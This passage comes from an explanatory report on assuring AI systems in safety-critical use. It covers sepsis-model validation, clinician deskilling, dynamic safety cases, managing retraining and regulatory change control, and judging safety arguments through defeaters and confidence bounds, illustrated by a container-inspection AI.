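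Other hospitals had the same problem. A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 in outside tests.

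The committee responsible for clinical AI at Michigan's hospital had decided to switch the model off in April 2020, before that study appeared. The pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising too many false alerts. In a supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend setting up such a committee, with expertise in both the AI and its clinical use, and working with the developer on continued monitoring.

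The study and the switch-off reflect different failures. The patients in the study were in hospital before the pandemic, so their missed cases suggest that the model was never good enough for that hospital, which is a failure of initial trustworthiness. The false alerts of 2020 came from drift. Staff notice false alerts as they happen, but they have no signal when the model misses a case, so the researchers had to go back through the records to count the misses.

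Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version ran live while the old one calculated its scores silently in the background, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The results below are ranges across the four systems, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases:

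| | Original model | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was clearly better, but it still needed local checking. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than expected. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count available, because the model's scores for them were too unstable to use. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that caught 60% of the rest would catch only about 42% of the total.

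The choice of measure can also change how well a model appears to perform. In another hospital study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, version 2 of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction was counted. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Measuring by hospital stay helps to show whether the model eventually identifies the right patients. Nurses responding to the alerts experience something closer to the per-prediction result, and may start to ignore the alerts.

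Many hospitals have not yet moved to the better version. In August 2025, 95 organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used the original, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues.

### When the people change

An AI can also affect the skills of the people who are supposed to take over from it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

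That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have come to rely on the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, so it cannot establish that the AI caused the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and something else at the centres may have changed, such as workload. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the AI, up from 795 in the first. The study also covered only 19 doctors and cannot show how long any loss of skill would last.

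The result is still a good reason to monitor people as well as software. The container site could switch off its AI for one shift a month and plant cracked containers, to see whether inspectors find as many as they did before they used the AI. It would need to record their detection rate before deployment, because nobody can measure it afterwards. Regular practice without the AI might also help inspectors keep their skill.

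### Safety cases that update with live data

In most industries, people periodically revise safety cases by hand. A dynamic safety case links its claims to live measurements, so new data change the status of the argument while the system runs. Denney and colleagues first presented the idea, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

The simplest monitors report only whether a claim in the safety case has been violated. If the container AI misses two planted cracks in five weeks, software marks the claim about its miss rate as violated, along with every claim that depends on it. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating the performance of safety-related AI, criticises existing monitors for typically giving only this yes-or-no result and not a probability of failure.

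Other versions calculate how far each result should change people's confidence. Suppose the container site's engineers think there is a 5% chance that the AI's miss rate has grown to 1 in 100, and a 95% chance that it is still 1 in 1,000. After five weeks and 300 planted cracks, Bayes' rule gives:

| Misses in 300 | Probability that the AI has drifted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 26% |
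| 3 | 78% |

A single miss makes drift slightly less likely than the original 5%, because an AI with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 22% chance of missing exactly one, while a drifted AI has a 15% chance and would more often miss several. Two misses raise the chance of drift to about one in four. Drift is still improbable, but the safety manager should have containers examined by hand while someone investigates, because drift would mean a tenfold increase in misses.

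The 2026 method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. People assessing a safety case can then tell a claim with little evidence from one with plenty of evidence on both sides. Results from the system in service can raise or lower confidence in a claim.

The calculation is only as reliable as the argument around it. The table considers only two possible miss rates, and the starting figure of 5% is a judgement. If the planted containers no longer resemble the real ones, every clean week will increase confidence in a false claim. Updating the numbers also does not correct for a claim missing from the argument, such as one about cracks around the lid weld. *CUBICS* adds that a system may be unable to identify with certainty which conditions it is operating in. If a car's sensors cannot detect whether it is raining, software cannot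 determine whether a failure counts against the claim about wet roads or the one about dry roads.

Lee and colleagues identify several obstacles to using dynamic safety cases for large, continuously changing AI systems. Live operation can produce more evidence than anyone can process. Automatically restructuring an argument when the AI's behaviour changes is computationally complex. Managing the evidence and revising the argument also lack common standards, and no existing automation can do them reliably. Developers and assessors would have to agree on which sources of live data to trust.

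Monitoring more indicators also produces more false alarms. The container site has five indicators and could run its dynamic safety case on a spreadsheet. A case with 100 independent indicators, each with a 4% chance of a false alarm in five weeks, would produce about four false alarms in that time even if nothing had changed. Its operators could set stricter thresholds for raising an alarm, but they would then detect real drift more slowly. They could also monitor fewer claims, but might leave out the one that fails.

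Software can safely send containers to be examined by hand as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold, since a mistake only wastes time. Relaxing a safeguard after a run of good results is riskier, because a faulty monitor could produce the same results. The site should leave that decision to a person who has checked that the monitor still works.

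## Deciding what to re-examine when something changes

Monitoring can reveal a change that nobody at the container site planned, such as the supplier's new matt coating. The site will also make changes of its own, such as retraining the AI or dropping a check to save money. In both cases, the engineers have to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. They can use the same four steps for any change:

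1. Identify what changed and what stayed the same.
2. Trace every claim in the safety case that relied on it.
3. Decide what to redo: the requirement, the evidence gathered before deployment, or only the monitoring.
4. Approve the change, restrict the system's use, or withdraw the system.

The first step depends on good records. Adelard recommends configuration control, which means recording the exact version of everything that affects the system's behaviour, including the training data, test data, algorithm, training process and finished model. The container site should also record the camera settings, the lamps, the container specification and the instructions for the second check.

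The second step can lead to claims that seem unrelated to the change. If the site retrains the AI, it must re-examine the second check as well as the AI's miss rate, because it measured that check on containers the old AI had missed. The new AI might miss equally few cracks, but fainter ones. If the second check missed 1 in 10 of those instead of 1 in 100, ten times as many cracked containers as the budget allows would enter the store.

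For the third step, the site must recalculate the requirement if the change affects what depends on the AI or what guards against its failure. It must collect the deployment evidence again if the change affects the AI or its inputs. If the site replaces only the software that records the results of planted cracks, it needs to recheck only the monitoring.

The fourth step includes weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend in their 2021 templates for Dstl. Not updating may be the greater risk if the system has a critical flaw. For example, an old version that misses 4 in 10 cracks on matt containers is dangerous even if the site tested it thoroughly on glossy ones.

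### Five changes at the container site

The table applies the third step to five common changes:

| Change | Requirement | Deployment evidence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Usually the same | Redo for the AI and the second check | Set new baselines |
| Supplier's model update | Usually the same | Redo, with less information about what changed | Watch for unannounced versions |
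| New site | Recalculate | Redo wherever the site differs | Set up again |
| Wider autonomy | Rises | Compare with the new limit | Detect drift sooner |
| Loss of a safeguard | Rises | Compare with the new limit | Detect drift sooner |

**Retraining.** Suppose the site retrains its AI on images of matt containers. Engineers can show fairly easily that a repair to conventional software has not introduced faults elsewhere, but Adelard warns that a change to a model's training can alter its behaviour in unpredictable ways that seem unrelated to the change. Even reordering the training data can matter. The new AI might therefore find more cracks on matt containers and fewer on glossy ones. Adelard concludes that any change to the data or the training process will probably require full revalidation. If the tests reveal a new kind of error, the site must also revisit its hazard analysis.

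The site's assistant runs on a rented model, which the supplier may update at any time. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* describes the same problem for makers of medical products. The site should ask in its contract for notice of updates and the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one. It could run both versions on the same questions and show staff only the old version's answers. If the supplier retires the old version before the tests are finished, staff should go back to reading the records themselves.

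**A new site.** Suppose a second site receives 40 cracked containers a year and has a second check that misses 1 in 50. With the same risk budget, the AI's limit would be:

0.0001 ÷ (40 × 0.02) = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

The first site's test on 2,995 cracked containers would not support this limit even if the cameras and containers were identical. Supporting it would take a test on about 24,000 cracked containers with no misses. Improving the second check until it missed only 1 in 400 would bring the limit back to 1 in 1,000.

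**Wider autonomy.** The first site might let the AI's "sound" verdict open the store's gate, with the second check examining only a random tenth of the containers beforehand. About 90% of the AI's misses would then enter the store, so the AI's limit would tighten from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. The model would be unchanged and its test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer show that it is good enough.

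Losing a safeguard raises the requirement in the same way, often without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the second check is a pressure test and the equipment breaks down for two weeks. If the AI misses exactly 1 in 1,000 cracked containers and the line keeps running, those two weeks will use up nearly four years of the risk budget. There is no time to gather evidence for a stricter limit, so the site should restrict the system by holding all the containers, about 190, until the equipment works again.

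### Why the old tests can mislead

After a change, engineers usually run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse. A failure reveals a problem at once, but a pass is much harder to interpret, particularly when the site reuses its old test set.

The old test set reflects only the old conditions, as do planted containers that are all glossy. If half of the current stock is matt and the retraining has not helped, the AI could get a perfect score on the old test while missing 1 in 5 cracks in service, which is 200 times the limit.

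The developers may also have used the old test images for training, especially if they built the new training set from every image they had. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar problem in certifying AI for machinery, where a model could memorise a fixed catalogue of tests, making a pass worthless. It suggests, among other measures, that the certification authority create realistic test data that the developers have not seen. The container site's independent testers could likewise replace part of their set of cracked containers before each new version.

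Even an uncontaminated test may be too small to detect deterioration. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained algorithm performs as well as the old one, but this is hard to show when failures are rare. Suppose the old AI misses 1 crack in 58,000 and the new one misses 1 in 5,800. The new AI misses ten times as many cracks, but it still has about a 60% chance of finding all 2,995 in the test. A pass supports the claim that the new AI meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, but not that it performs as well as the old one.

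Two versions can also have the same total score but make different errors. If both miss three containers, the site should check whether they are the same three, because three new misses at the lid weld might be more dangerous than three old ones in the wall.

### Putting a change into service

In their template for adaptation and change, Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument into three claims. For retraining on matt containers, the site might write:

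- The agreed change is adequate: retraining is the right response to the matt coating, and the guards still suit the new AI.
- The site has implemented and deployed the change correctly: the new version passes its tests, and the line is running that version.
- The arrangements for change are adequate: the site can handle urgent faults, routine updates and slow changes such as new regulations.

One of the template's defeaters is that engineers may be unable to trace a change in a learned component to a particular requirement. More testing can partly compensate, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that doubt may remain, and the defeater should then stay visible in the safety case. They also advise identifying the necessary evidence before making the change. The container site, for example, should make its cracked matt containers before it retrains the AI, because managers will be reluctant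 to wait for them once a new version is ready.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a phased roll-out when the effects of a change are uncertain. The container site could run both versions and have a worker examine any container that either one flags. Together, they cannot miss more cracks than the new AI alone, and they would cause at most about 100 needless examinations a year if both meet the false-alarm limit. But only about 10 cracked containers would arrive in that year, so the trial would expose crashes and false alarms much better than it would measure the miss rate.

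A phased roll-out across several sites also puts different versions in service at the same time. The template requires the operator to show that these versions can interact safely. Even if the container AIs never exchange data, an inspector who moves between sites might apply habits learned with one version to another.

Some systems have to be withdrawn because they have reached the end of their life or have a fault that leaves no safe way to use them. The site must then also decide what to do about the containers the AI has already passed. Suppose it discovers that the AI missed 4 of the 10 cracked containers in one year. If the second check worked as expected, the chance that a cracked container is in the store is about 4%. That is 400 times the yearly risk budget, but checking whether one is there could mean handling nearly 5,000 radioactive containers again. Records of each container's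 coating and of the AI version that examined it would narrow the search.

### Systems that continue to learn

If the AI adjusts itself after every container, the site will soon be using a version that nobody has tested. The safety case then needs the broader claim that every version the learning process could produce from permitted inputs will be safe.

This claim is sometimes easy to support. Suppose the container AI gives each image a crack score from 0 to 100 and flags anything above a threshold, which software may adjust between 40 and 60. Raising the threshold can only increase misses, and lowering it can only increase false alarms. Testing for misses at 60 and for false alarms at 40 therefore covers every permitted setting.

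If the AI can adjust millions of weights, assessors cannot simply test the worst combination, because nobody knows which one it is. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change is safe, and would limit continuous learning to uses that can tolerate any future behaviour. Learning can also reinforce a mistake. If the AI learns from an inspector's decisions, and the inspector defers to the AI when it misjudges a faint crack, the AI will learn its own error as a correct answer.

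Regulators have begun to treat these systems separately. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned AI", which is trained before deployment, from "learning AI", which adapts in operation and needs additional oversight. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour". Locherer and colleagues complain that the term could mean learning either before or after deployment.

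A site can get much of the benefit of continuous learning by collecting data in service, retraining a separate copy, and testing that copy before using it. Each new version goes through the same procedure as any other retraining.

### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

If a manufacturer has to apply to a regulator before every retraining, patients may wait a long time for improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

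A plan has three parts. If the container AI were a medical device, its plan might look like this:

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and their limits | Retrain up to twice a year on new images from the same camera |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change | Test each version on fresh cracked containers against the limit of 1 in 1,000, and retest the second check |
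| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | A new version may miss cracks that the second check also misses |

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published principles for such plans in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which covers all medical device software. The principles limit planned changes to those that keep the device within its original intended use, and recommend a mechanism to stop any change that fails its acceptance criteria. Revising the plan will usually require new authorisation. Under these principles, a plan for the container AI could cover retraining, but probably not letting the AI open the store's gate, because that would change what the AI is for.

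FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019. The 2024 edition of its guidance reported strong interest from manufacturers, but that does not show how many use the plans. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Congress explicitly authorised the plans in 2022, although FDA had accepted some before then. Adoption elsewhere is uneven. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the insurer Medmarc, reports that Australia's guidance was still a draft in September 2026.

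Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan because a change to the underlying model, the prompts, the documents it retrieves or its guardrails can change its behaviour. In an August 2026 discussion paper, which is not policy, FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before such a device reaches the market and relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. This approach is reasonable for errors that are frequent and easy to see, but much less so for rare, silent ones like the container AI's misses, which monitoring detects slowly.

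### Modification and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) also allows for planned changes. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. This is a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. If the system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

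A customer can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A hospital that retrains a purchased AI on its own patients' data could therefore become legally responsible for the system as well as its own use of it.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Locherer and colleagues explain that the technical documentation must also reflect the system's current state after deployment. They think safety performance indicators could form part of the monitoring plan, though neither the Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires a safety case. They expect smaller companies to struggle with the cost of the necessary tools and processes.

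These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. This spares providers from reassessing old products but could tempt them to delay useful updates.

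The American and European approaches both reward planning changes in advance. Submitting a plan to FDA is optional, and FDA reviews it before authorising the device. Under the EU Act, planned changes are part of the conformity assessment, which the provider or an outside body carries out, depending on the system. The effects of retraining are still hard to predict under either approach, so both depend heavily on the tests that each new version must pass.

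### When small changes add up

There is a good safety argument for pre-approval. A manufacturer that can repair a known weakness in a month exposes fewer people to it than one that must wait a year for permission. Agreeing on the tests in advance also makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

A long series of approved changes could produce a system that nobody has assessed as a whole. The way the acceptance test is written could be enough to cause this. Suppose the test allows each new version to miss up to 10% more cracks than the one it replaces. After ten versions, the AI could miss 2.6 times as many as the original. Comparing every version with a fixed limit instead of with its predecessor prevents this build-up.

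Changes to different parts of the system are harder to control. Suppose the container site installs a better second check, which misses only 1 in 1,000 of the cracked containers that get past the AI. One team then correctly relaxes the AI's limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A year later, another team wants to return to the old second check to save money. Its copy of the safety case still lists the AI's limit as 1 in 1,000, so the change appears to stay within the budget. But it could let ten times as many cracked containers into the store as the budget allows, even though each team calculated correctly for the system described in its documents.

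IMDRF recommends assessing the impact of planned changes individually and together, testing them as a group where applicable, and keeping the plan under strict version control. Bloomfield and colleagues want the site to update, review and reissue the whole safety case after each design change, and to check periodically whether its assumptions about hazards still hold. In the example, an up-to-date safety case would have shown the second team that the AI's limit had changed.

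These safeguards don't fully resolve the worry, because a plan can only cover combinations of changes that somebody expected. The container site could therefore let its pre-approval of changes expire, for instance after three years or six new versions. It would then have to repeat the hazard analysis and test the complete system, including the people, before making more changes.

A pre-approved plan can spare the site the wait for a regulator's decision. But Adelard advises full revalidation after any retraining, so the site still needs about 3,000 convincing cracks to show that each new version meets the limit.

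## Joining the three claims and judging the whole case

The container site may have a sound requirement, a clean trial and a careful monitoring plan but still no good reason to think its store is safe. For example, the trial may have used different containers from those the requirement covers, or the monitoring may track a failure that the trial never counted. A safety case therefore also needs statements that connect its claims, and a reviewer should examine these as closely as the claims.

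### The container argument in full

The top-level claim is about the site, not the AI. Aviation works in the same way. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The site's top-level claim might read: "For containers of the listed type, the expected number of cracked containers that enter the store undetected is at most 0.0001 a year, for the next three years." Three claims support it:

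| Claim | What it states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Required trustworthiness | The site stays within its budget if the AI misses at most 1 in 1,000 cracked containers | A study of how the containers leak; records showing about 10 cracked containers a year |
| Initial trustworthiness | The AI misses at most 1 in 1,000 on the day it enters service | A trial on 2,995 cracked containers with no misses; a data log showing that the developers never saw them |
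| Continued trustworthiness | If the miss rate rises later, the site will find out and examine containers by hand | Results from planted cracks; a drill in which the safety manager stopped the line |

All three could be true and the top-level claim still false. Four linking statements close the gap:

- Same operating conditions: the camera, lamps, containers and mix of cracks in the trial match those at the site.
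- Same definition of failure: the requirement, the trial and the monitors all count a miss as a container that has a crack at least 0.1 mm wide and that the AI passes.
- Safeguards still in place: every container the AI passes goes through the second check, which misses at most 1 in 100 of the AI's misses.
- A response faster than harm accrues: after a change, the site stops relying on the AI before the extra misses use up the budget.

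In CAE these are side claims, and each needs its own evidence. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of an argument to be deductive, meaning that the lower claims guarantee the claim above them rather than just make it likely. A step can rarely be deductive early in a project. Until it is, they suggest filling the gap with a side claim that something is missing, and leaving that claim without evidence as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

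Trying to make the container argument deductive exposes a flaw. An AI that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 uses the whole budget in normal operation, which leaves nothing for the weeks between a change and its detection. The site could reserve half the budget for those weeks and lower the AI's limit to 1 in 2,000, but a trial with no misses would then need about 5,990 cracked containers. If the site has the space, it could instead keep the limit and hold containers outside the store for a few weeks, so that it could still reach most of the cracked containers a drifting AI had missed.

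### How a case fails at the joints

Suppose the testers built their set of 2,995 by photographing cracked containers and keeping those whose crack an inspector could see in the image. The trial would then test the AI only on cracks that show in photographs, although the requirement covers all cracks in the metal. If 1 crack in 20 doesn't show in a photograph, the AI could get a perfect score and still miss 1 cracked container in 20, which is 50 times the limit. Planted cracks would not reveal the problem if staff chose them in the same way. An engineer who checked only the requirement and a statistician who checked only the count would both miss it.

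The definition of failure can also change after the trial. Suppose the AI gave no verdict on 30 of 3,025 cracked containers, and the testers left those out because the line stops when there is no verdict. A year later, to avoid stoppages, the site starts sending such containers on as if the AI had passed them. The effective miss rate is now about 1 in 100, although the trial report is accurate and nobody has changed the AI.

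Evidence from different operating conditions has some value, but perhaps much less than it appears to. In a worked example for autonomous vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting can replace only about 120 in a new one, even though adverse scenarios are rarer there. These numbers depend on assumed starting beliefs, so the container site cannot apply the same ratio and would have to justify its own.

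For the safeguards, the usual error is to cite a good figure for the wrong thing. The site might report that its second check misses 1 in 100 cracked containers, having measured this on ordinary cracks instead of those the AI missed. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives limits for two checks when nobody has shown that they fail independently. If their failure probabilities are a and b, then:

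max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the probability that the AI and the second check both miss a crack could be anywhere from 0 to 0.001. At the upper end, the second check catches none of the AI's misses, and the site lets through 0.01 cracked containers a year, 100 times its budget. More tests of the second check on ordinary cracks would not rule this out.

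The response may also be too slow. If the site compares its images with the trial's once a month, matt containers could arrive for a month before anyone noticed. With the AI missing 4 in 10 of the cracked ones, that month would use up about 33 years of the risk budget, even though the site had followed its monitoring plan. To prevent this, the site could check the coating of each delivery, or keep each month's containers out of the store until it has compared the images.

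### Recording doubts and resolving them

Each of these problems is a defeater, and Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or does not properly connect to the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In Assurance 2.0, the authors of a safety case search for both, record them in the case, and resolve each one by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. The site's record might include:

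| Defeater | Kind | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The trial used only cracks that were visible in photographs | Undercutting | Find cracks with dye and repeat the trial |
| Another site reports that the same AI missed 6 of 500 cracked containers | Rebutting | Show that a relevant condition differs there, or withdraw the claim |
| The second check has never faced the AI's own misses | Undercutting | Test it on them, or set a stricter limit for the AI |

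Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard of indefeasibility allows this if people have examined each remaining doubt and made a conscious decision about it, and if no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This standard is demanding, but people can still label an awkward problem "accepted" to avoid dealing with it. The case should therefore record who accepted each doubt, why, and how much harm would follow if that person was wrong.

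A simple way to track progress is to count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means that 18 of 20 defeaters are resolved. The count doesn't measure how much confidence each resolution adds, so the two that remain could be trivial or fatal. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing which defeaters to tackle first by considering how much each could reduce confidence in the top-level claim, whether it breaks the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

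To judge whether evidence is too weak, a reviewer can ask whether a bad system would have produced it too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, in which e is the evidence and c the claim:

weight = [P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] ÷ [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

Suppose a good AI misses 1 crack in 58,000 and a bad one misses 1 in 1,000. In a trial on 2,995 cracks, the good AI has a 95% chance of finding them all and the bad one has a 5% chance, so a perfect score has a weight of 0.9. In a trial on only 200 cracks, the chances are 99.7% and 82%, so the same perfect score has a weight of about 0.1. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating the weight in most cases, but they think asking the question is useful even when the answers are only "low", "medium" or "high".

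Asking the same question also reveals loosely worded claims, such as "the AI passed 2,995 tests". Almost any AI will eventually pass that many if the testers ignore the failures in between. The claim should be that the AI passed 2,995 tests in succession and that no other failures occurred.

### Arguing the opposite

A reviewer can go further and write a counter-case, a safety case for the opposite conclusion, as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did. For the container site, the top claim would be that cracked containers enter the store more often than the budget allows. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the original case and turning the defeaters its authors say they have resolved into claims, and its claims into possible defeaters.

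For example, the original case claims that the AI and the second check work independently. A reviewer trying to disprove this would look for anything the two share, and might notice that both results go into the same records. Suppose the software swaps the numbers of two neighbouring containers once in 1,000 times. A cracked container would get its neighbour's clean results from both checks. Even if both checks were perfect, about 0.01 cracked containers a year would enter the store, which is 100 times the budget.

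That is enough to defeat the case, because every part of the original must hold, so a counter-case needs only one strong defeater. The site would have to measure how often the records go wrong, or attach a label to the container itself. A completely separate team can also raise irrelevant objections in its counter-case, so reviewers need to understand the original argument before they attack it.

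### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. The standard example, from the Nimrod inquiry, is a safety case that declared the aircraft safe while many of its risks were still open.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the concern is natural and consider diligent outside reviewers a good defence. But these reviewers usually appear only occasionally, and mostly near the end, when changing the system is expensive. Under Assurance 2.0, authors are instead meant to face challenges at every step. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to avoid the opposite error, in which anxious authors add unnecessary evidence "just in case" and assessors reject good systems.

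People had already written down many of the Nimrod's open risks, but recording them was not enough. The rules of Assurance 2.0 would have made the safety case's conclusion much harder to write, because each unresolved defeater would have blocked the claim above it until somebody dealt with it or openly accepted it. A biased author can still close a defeater with a bad argument, so Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company to find flaws.

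There is little evidence of how well these remedies work. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" with training and research projects, but had not yet evaluated counter-cases. The DeepMind reviewers found serious gaps, though nobody knows how many they would have found without Assurance 2.0. The main argument for counter-cases is that they take little effort compared with the harm an accident could do, and that they give somebody a reason to look for problems.

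### What a small doubt does to the failure rate

Even a thorough search leaves some doubt. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) argue that no one can know infallibly that an AI system is safe, so a claim backed by a safety case can always turn out to be false. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much the chance that such a claim is false could add to the risk.

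Suppose an expert claims that the AI's miss rate is at most y, and has doubt x, the probability that the claim is false. The expert says nothing more about the miss rate. The worst case consistent with these beliefs is:

1. If the claim is true, which has probability 1 − x, the miss rate is as high as the claim allows, namely y.
2. If the claim is false, which has probability x, the AI misses every crack.

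The probability that the AI misses the next cracked container is then at most:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For a claim of 1 in 1,000 with 5% doubt, the bound is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051, which is roughly 50 times what the site requires. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, so proving a lower miss rate with the same doubt would hardly help, and even a claim that the AI never misses would leave a bound of 0.05.

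To bring the bound down to 0.001, both the claimed miss rate and the doubt must be below 0.001. If the site claimed a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, its doubt could be no more than about 0.09%, so it would need about 99.91% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this is very strict. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues think nobody would believe an expert who claimed to be that confident.

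The 5% in this calculation is a degree of belief and does not follow directly from the trial's 95% confidence. An AI that misses every crack could not have found 2,995 of them in the trial, so this worst case is plausible only if the trial was misleading, perhaps because the artificial cracks looked nothing like real ones. A large trial does not remove this doubt. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, a vision component detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones. Based on sample size alone, the uncertainty was only 0.0008, so the method adds more uncertainty to account for doubts about data quality.

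Doubts about the parts of a case also add up. The container argument has three claims and four linking statements, and the top-level claim depends on all seven. With 1% doubt in each, the total doubt could be as high as 7%. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a cyber inability case required 99.3% confidence in each part, which they thought would be very hard to achieve.

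Even when experts are confident that a system is reliable, their remaining doubt can raise the failure rate they should expect. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety function. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet the average failure rate implied by their beliefs was 1 in 100, because they saw a small chance that it was much worse. Some assessors already allow for such doubt informally. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, doubts about how developers had produced the protection software led to a tenfold cut in the reliability claimed for it.

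Bloomfield and colleagues also support a companion to ALARP, under which confidence in a claim should be as high as reasonably practicable. This would give a site a reason to pay for an independent trial even if the trial changed nothing about the AI.

There are good reasons not to use a single confidence figure as a pass mark. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review in which Graydon and Holloway tested 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway altered each method's original examples and got implausible results from all 12. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a method that treats claims differently depending on how independent and diverse they are. Confidence calculations are most useful for finding which doubt matters most.

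### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The obvious reply is that a false claim would not make the AI useless. If the site could show that the AI would still miss at most 1 crack in 100, the bound would become:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145

This is only about one and a half times the requirement, rather than 50. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this reply in 2007, but warned that such a cap is harder to defend because the evidence for it has to remain good when the main claim fails. If the main trial was misleading because its artificial cracks were too easy, another trial on similar cracks would not support the cap. A clean trial on 299 real cracked containers would be much better evidence, and 50 sites could pool that many in about seven months.

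The cap can be wrong too. If there is a 5% doubt in the cap, and the AI misses everything when the cap is wrong, the bound rises to about 0.0039, which is roughly four times the requirement but still far below 0.051.

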